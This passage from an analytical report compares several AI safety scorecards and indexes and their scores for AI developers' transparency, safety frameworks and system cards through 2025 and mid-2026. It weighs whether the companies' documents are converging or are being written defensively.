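They also rated different companies. Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists scores for four newcomers: 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so adding companies that disclose little may account for roughly half of the fall.

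Harder indicators can't fully explain the other half, since every company faced the same ones. Amazon lost only two points and Anthropic five, while IBM and Writer gained. Stanford (2025) reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

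The 2025 scores range from 14 to 95, the highest score any company has received in the three editions. Quality varies widely, but the largest American developers seem to have moved closer together. In 2023, Meta and OpenAI scored well above the average, Google and Anthropic scored close to it, and Amazon scored well below it. In 2025, all five companies, which belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, were in a middle group that averaged 36.

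Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. That is close to the argument that developers publish only as much as they need to pass. The evidence is thin because it comes from five companies and the researchers changed the indicators between the two years. Amazon also probably reached the middle by becoming more open, while Meta and OpenAI became less open.

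### Grades from a panel of experts

The AI Safety Index relies on expert judgement. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts then grade the areas they know, on a scale from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3). They apply absolute standards and decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

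The table shows the overall scores in the latest edition and the two before it, which the Future of Life Institute published in July and December 2025.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
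| Alibaba Cloud | Not rated | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not rated | Not rated | 0.33 |

Among the eight companies that appear in both of the last two editions, scores moved further apart. The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 1.69 points to 2.19, and the standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, rose from 0.64 to 0.77.

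Almost all of this change happened among the weaker companies. In December 2025, the five below the top three scored between 0.98 and 1.17, but by July 2026 they ranged from 0.47 to 1.32. None of the top three moved by more than 0.07. In December, the Future of Life Institute had written that recent steps by some of the weaker companies could help close the gap in the next edition, but only Meta's score went up.

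The longer record shows no steady trend. Among the seven companies in all three editions, the gap between the best and worst scores narrowed from 2.27 points to 1.65, then widened to 2.19. Some of the movement also has little to do with the companies' conduct. In 2026 the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, and one new expert joined the panel. xAI's score fell by almost half in the first edition for which it did not return the survey.

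Overall scores also reflect matters such as benchmark results and the treatment of whistleblowers, which are poor evidence about system cards. Two of the six areas are more relevant. The first, "Risk Assessment", covers how a company tests its current models and how openly it describes its elicitation. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a B in this area and Google DeepMind a C+. In July 2026, all three got a C+. They converged in quality because Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades fell.

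Grades for "Safety Frameworks" moved the other way. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a C+ in December. By July, Anthropic had a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The changes in both areas are small enough that a seven-member panel could produce them by changing its mind about one or two indicators.

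The index isn't neutral on policy, either. One panellist runs Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. One indicator under "Information Sharing" is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company with excellent system cards could still do badly on that indicator.

### What safety frameworks commit companies to

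SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, rates only the safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0%, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher assessed each criterion first, and two others reviewed all the scores.

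Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. Six of the 12 companies scored between 16% and 21%. Companies with similar totals can score very differently on individual parts, so this clustering does not necessarily mean they have converged on a low standard. Microsoft scored 18% overall and xAI 16%, but Microsoft scored 7% for identifying risks and 28% for treating them, while xAI scored 22% and 5%.

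Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found in any framework for each criterion. If all the frameworks had the same content, the ceiling would equal the best company's score. The table compares the two.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
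| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

The companies have different strengths in governance. The Emirati company G42 has a dedicated risk committee, OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group, and NVIDIA promises regular safety drills. A company that combined these practices would score much higher than any company does now.

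In analysing and evaluating risks, the ceiling equals OpenAI's own score, so OpenAI would gain almost nothing by adopting the other 11 companies' practices. This part of the framework includes how much risk a company will accept and which measurable results would trigger stronger safeguards. The whole industry is weak on these points, which are central to the complaint about vague thresholds, and no company offers a much better example to follow.

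These scores have several limits. SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. The criteria mostly test whether a framework contains a commitment, so a company could score well on thresholds even if it set them far too high. The ratings also cover Anthropic's policy as it stood before the company loosened its commitment to pause in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

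SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, included system cards. Stelling and colleagues dropped the cards partly because their depth varied even between models from the same company, which made consistent scoring difficult. That variation is slight evidence that the cards have not become uniform.

AI Lab Watch covered a wider range of conduct. Stein-Perlman (2025), who ran the site alone, listed actions that companies could take to improve safety and collected public information on whether seven companies had taken them. Under "Planning", which covers preparing for dangerous abilities to appear soon, Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1%, and the other four 0%. The site was last updated in September 2025, so it offers no evidence about 2026.

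In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote of the scores, "I don't feel great about the numbers". One reader thought it silly to give percentages based on guesswork and asked what a score of 50% or 37% meant. The question applies to most scorecards, since whoever chooses the criteria and weights largely decides what full marks require.

A company's rank can depend on what the scorecard rates. SaferAI put Meta (21%) slightly above Google DeepMind (20%) because Meta made firmer commitments about studying threats and monitoring models after release. AI Lab Watch, which also counted safety research and other conduct, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

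### Why xAI gets both 80% and an F

The scorecards disagree most sharply about xAI. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) presents an automated system that rates the public documentation of AI models. The system searches the web for information on each item in a checklist, and three language models vote on whether the information is detailed, merely mentioned or absent. Safety tests and severe risks make up 45% of the total score. Rating 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while smaller companies scored between 40% and 65%.

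The Future of Life Institute's panel gave xAI an F overall, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. That part of the grade doesn't concern xAI's documents. But xAI also got a D- for "Risk Assessment" and a D for its safety framework, and both areas overlap with the Atlas checklist.

The usual explanation for such a gap is that a checklist measures whether a statement is present, while a panel judges its substance. One panellist found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including weak elicitation and no results on whether its models can do AI research. The Atlas checklist has no entry for either, so xAI lost no points for them. Mamirov and colleagues give less credit for vague statements, but a detailed description of a poor test can still get full marks under their system.

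A checklist's score also depends on which items it includes. The Transparency Index, another checklist, gave xAI only 14 points out of 100. Many of its indicators concern training data, computing power and effects on society, while the Atlas gives more weight to safety topics that most developers already cover in their system cards. The two projects also examined different models and gathered their information differently. The Atlas's 80% and the Index's 14 can therefore both be accurate, but neither would help a hospital much in deciding whether to trust Grok.

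The panel's grade is a more convincing judgment of xAI's safety testing because the reviewers named specific tests that were missing. They may have overstated their claim that no procedure connects xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, since xAI did set a limit on lying. But xAI exempted its coding model, which supports the panel's broader view that the thresholds don't bind the company.

Outsiders can't retrace the panel's reasoning, since the experts give grades without fixed weights and the institute doesn't publish who gave which grade. SaferAI's scores are much easier to check, because Stelling and colleagues printed quotations and reasons for all 780 of them.

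Checklists and panels both depend on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it must assume official reports are truthful, and that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Under either method, a developer that tested carefully but wrote a thin system card would score badly, and one that described tests it had never run might score well.

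### Writing for the score

Once a scorecard influences a company's reputation, the company has a reason to write whatever earns points. Mamirov and colleagues accept that developers might concentrate on the most heavily weighted items and neglect the rest. They think requiring detail, using three graders and comparing companies make this harder. These precautions would stop a company from earning points with an empty heading, but not with two pages of accurate detail about an easy test.

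Writing for the score can still benefit readers by leading companies to publish facts they had kept to themselves. In 2024, the Transparency Index began asking companies to submit reports on the indicators, and each company rated in both years published something new. On average, companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, this information made up about half their points. Such gains may not last, however, as AI21 Labs later disclosed nothing about computing power.

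Companies may also stop cooperating. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, but in 2025 only 30% did. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A low score may therefore mean that a company didn't take part, not that it became more secretive, although declining to take part also shows a lack of openness.

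A company might make a promise in its safety framework to earn credit and then not keep it. Stelling and colleagues say that public ratings may encourage this, and that their method would overrate such a company. A company could also raise its score under their criteria by copying its competitors' best provisions, even if it lacked the staff or procedures to carry them out. If many companies did that, their SaferAI scores would rise and converge without any change in their conduct. The low scores so far suggest that this hasn't happened on a large scale.

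### Similar headings

Mamirov and colleagues' *AI Transparency Atlas* found 947 different section names in the documents it examined, which suggests that the documents have not converged on a common format. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, information about evaluation under 52, and information about licences under eight.

However, nearly all of those documents came from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model and write a card for it. Only five were from leading developers. The figure shows that AI documentation as a whole has no common format, but it is weak evidence about system cards from the largest companies.

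Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed those five documents separately and found clear differences in emphasis. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 included studies of the model's inner workings and its possible welfare. OpenAI's for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised environmental effects, and xAI's for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. These differences would be hard to explain if developers had settled on one generic document by late 2025.

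Safety frameworks are more alike. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, found capability thresholds in nine of 12 frameworks and measures to protect a model's weights in 11. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of 12 companies monitor between two and four types of risk, usually from the same short list. A shared structure is to be expected, because the companies wrote their frameworks to meet the commitments they had made in Seoul, which required thresholds.

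METR stresses that each policy is still distinct. NVIDIA and Cohere give more attention to risks in particular fields of use, and xAI and Magic rely much more than most on numerical benchmarks. None of these comparisons covers several years, so they can't show whether the documents are becoming more alike. California's law and the EU code now require developers to cover many of the same topics, which will probably make future documents more similar in outline, whatever developers intend.

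### Gaps that companies share

The evidence that the frameworks share gaps is much stronger. Stelling and colleagues gave all 12 frameworks 0% for a commitment to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. No company scored above 10% for a process to discover new types of risk, and none reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. None published estimates of how likely or how severe its main dangers were.

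The Future of Life Institute's expert panel found similar weaknesses in 2026. No company had tested its flagship models in the institute's index with a human uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds. In the Transparency Index, no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

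These findings are consistent with the STREAM comparison, in which all three reports failed to meet the same seven criteria. But the scorecards are not independent, so when two of them report the same gap, one's finding may have come from the other. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks, as well as AI Lab Watch's records of safety research. The Atlas checklist draws on the Transparency Index.

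Many of the gaps also appear to be old. Companies have disclosed little about their training data in all three editions of the Transparency Index, which makes their documents similar but doesn't show that they are converging. The clearest sign of recent change is in human uplift trials. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted the lack of such a trial in one leading company's latest round of tests as a deterioration, which implies that the company had run one before. By July 2026, all the companies lacked one. The panel noted that four leading developers have also weakened their promises to pause.

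At least one other gap has begun to close. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's reports, which is a step towards the commitment that no framework contained when SaferAI scored them.

A shared gap is more likely to be a sign of defensive writing if it would be easy to fill. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so leaving out such estimates may simply be honest. A search for new kinds of danger is also difficult to specify in advance. But a company doesn't need new science to promise that it won't suppress an evaluator's findings, or to state the size of its model. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in 2025 on basic information such as a model's size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM.

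IBM scored 95 points, which shows that a company can disclose far more than most do. It met six indicators that no other company met. Like all three of the highest scorers in 2025, IBM sells mainly to businesses. Business customers may demand this information before they buy, which would support the view that companies disclose more when readers reward them for it. The comparison is limited because a company that isn't competing to build the most powerful model has fewer secrets to protect and fewer alarming test results to explain.

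None of the five scorecards measures how generic or defensive a document is. They record that a company omitted something, but not whether a lawyer removed it, the staff forgot it or the company never did the work. SaferAI comes closest by giving lower scores to discretionary phrases. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. Such phrases protect a company from the charge that it broke a promise, though they may also reflect real doubt about what a future model will require.

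A better test would be to score system cards from the same developers against the same detailed criteria every year, then compare the wording of the weakest sections. STREAM supplies such criteria for biology and chemistry. Applying it to one card from each of the three leading developers in 2025 and 2026 would show whether the seven shared gaps had shrunk. This would take much less work than a full index.

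### Scorecards since July 2026

Nobody seems to have published a new general scorecard of safety documents since the AI Safety Index in July 2026. Newer projects, such as the leaderboard of safeguards FAR.AI announced in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), test the models themselves. On 2 December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

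These results make it more important to know whether the documents are converging, though they can't show whether that is happening. When models differ this much in safety, readers should be able to tell from the system cards which models are safer. Comparing each card with the results of tests like these would show whether they can.
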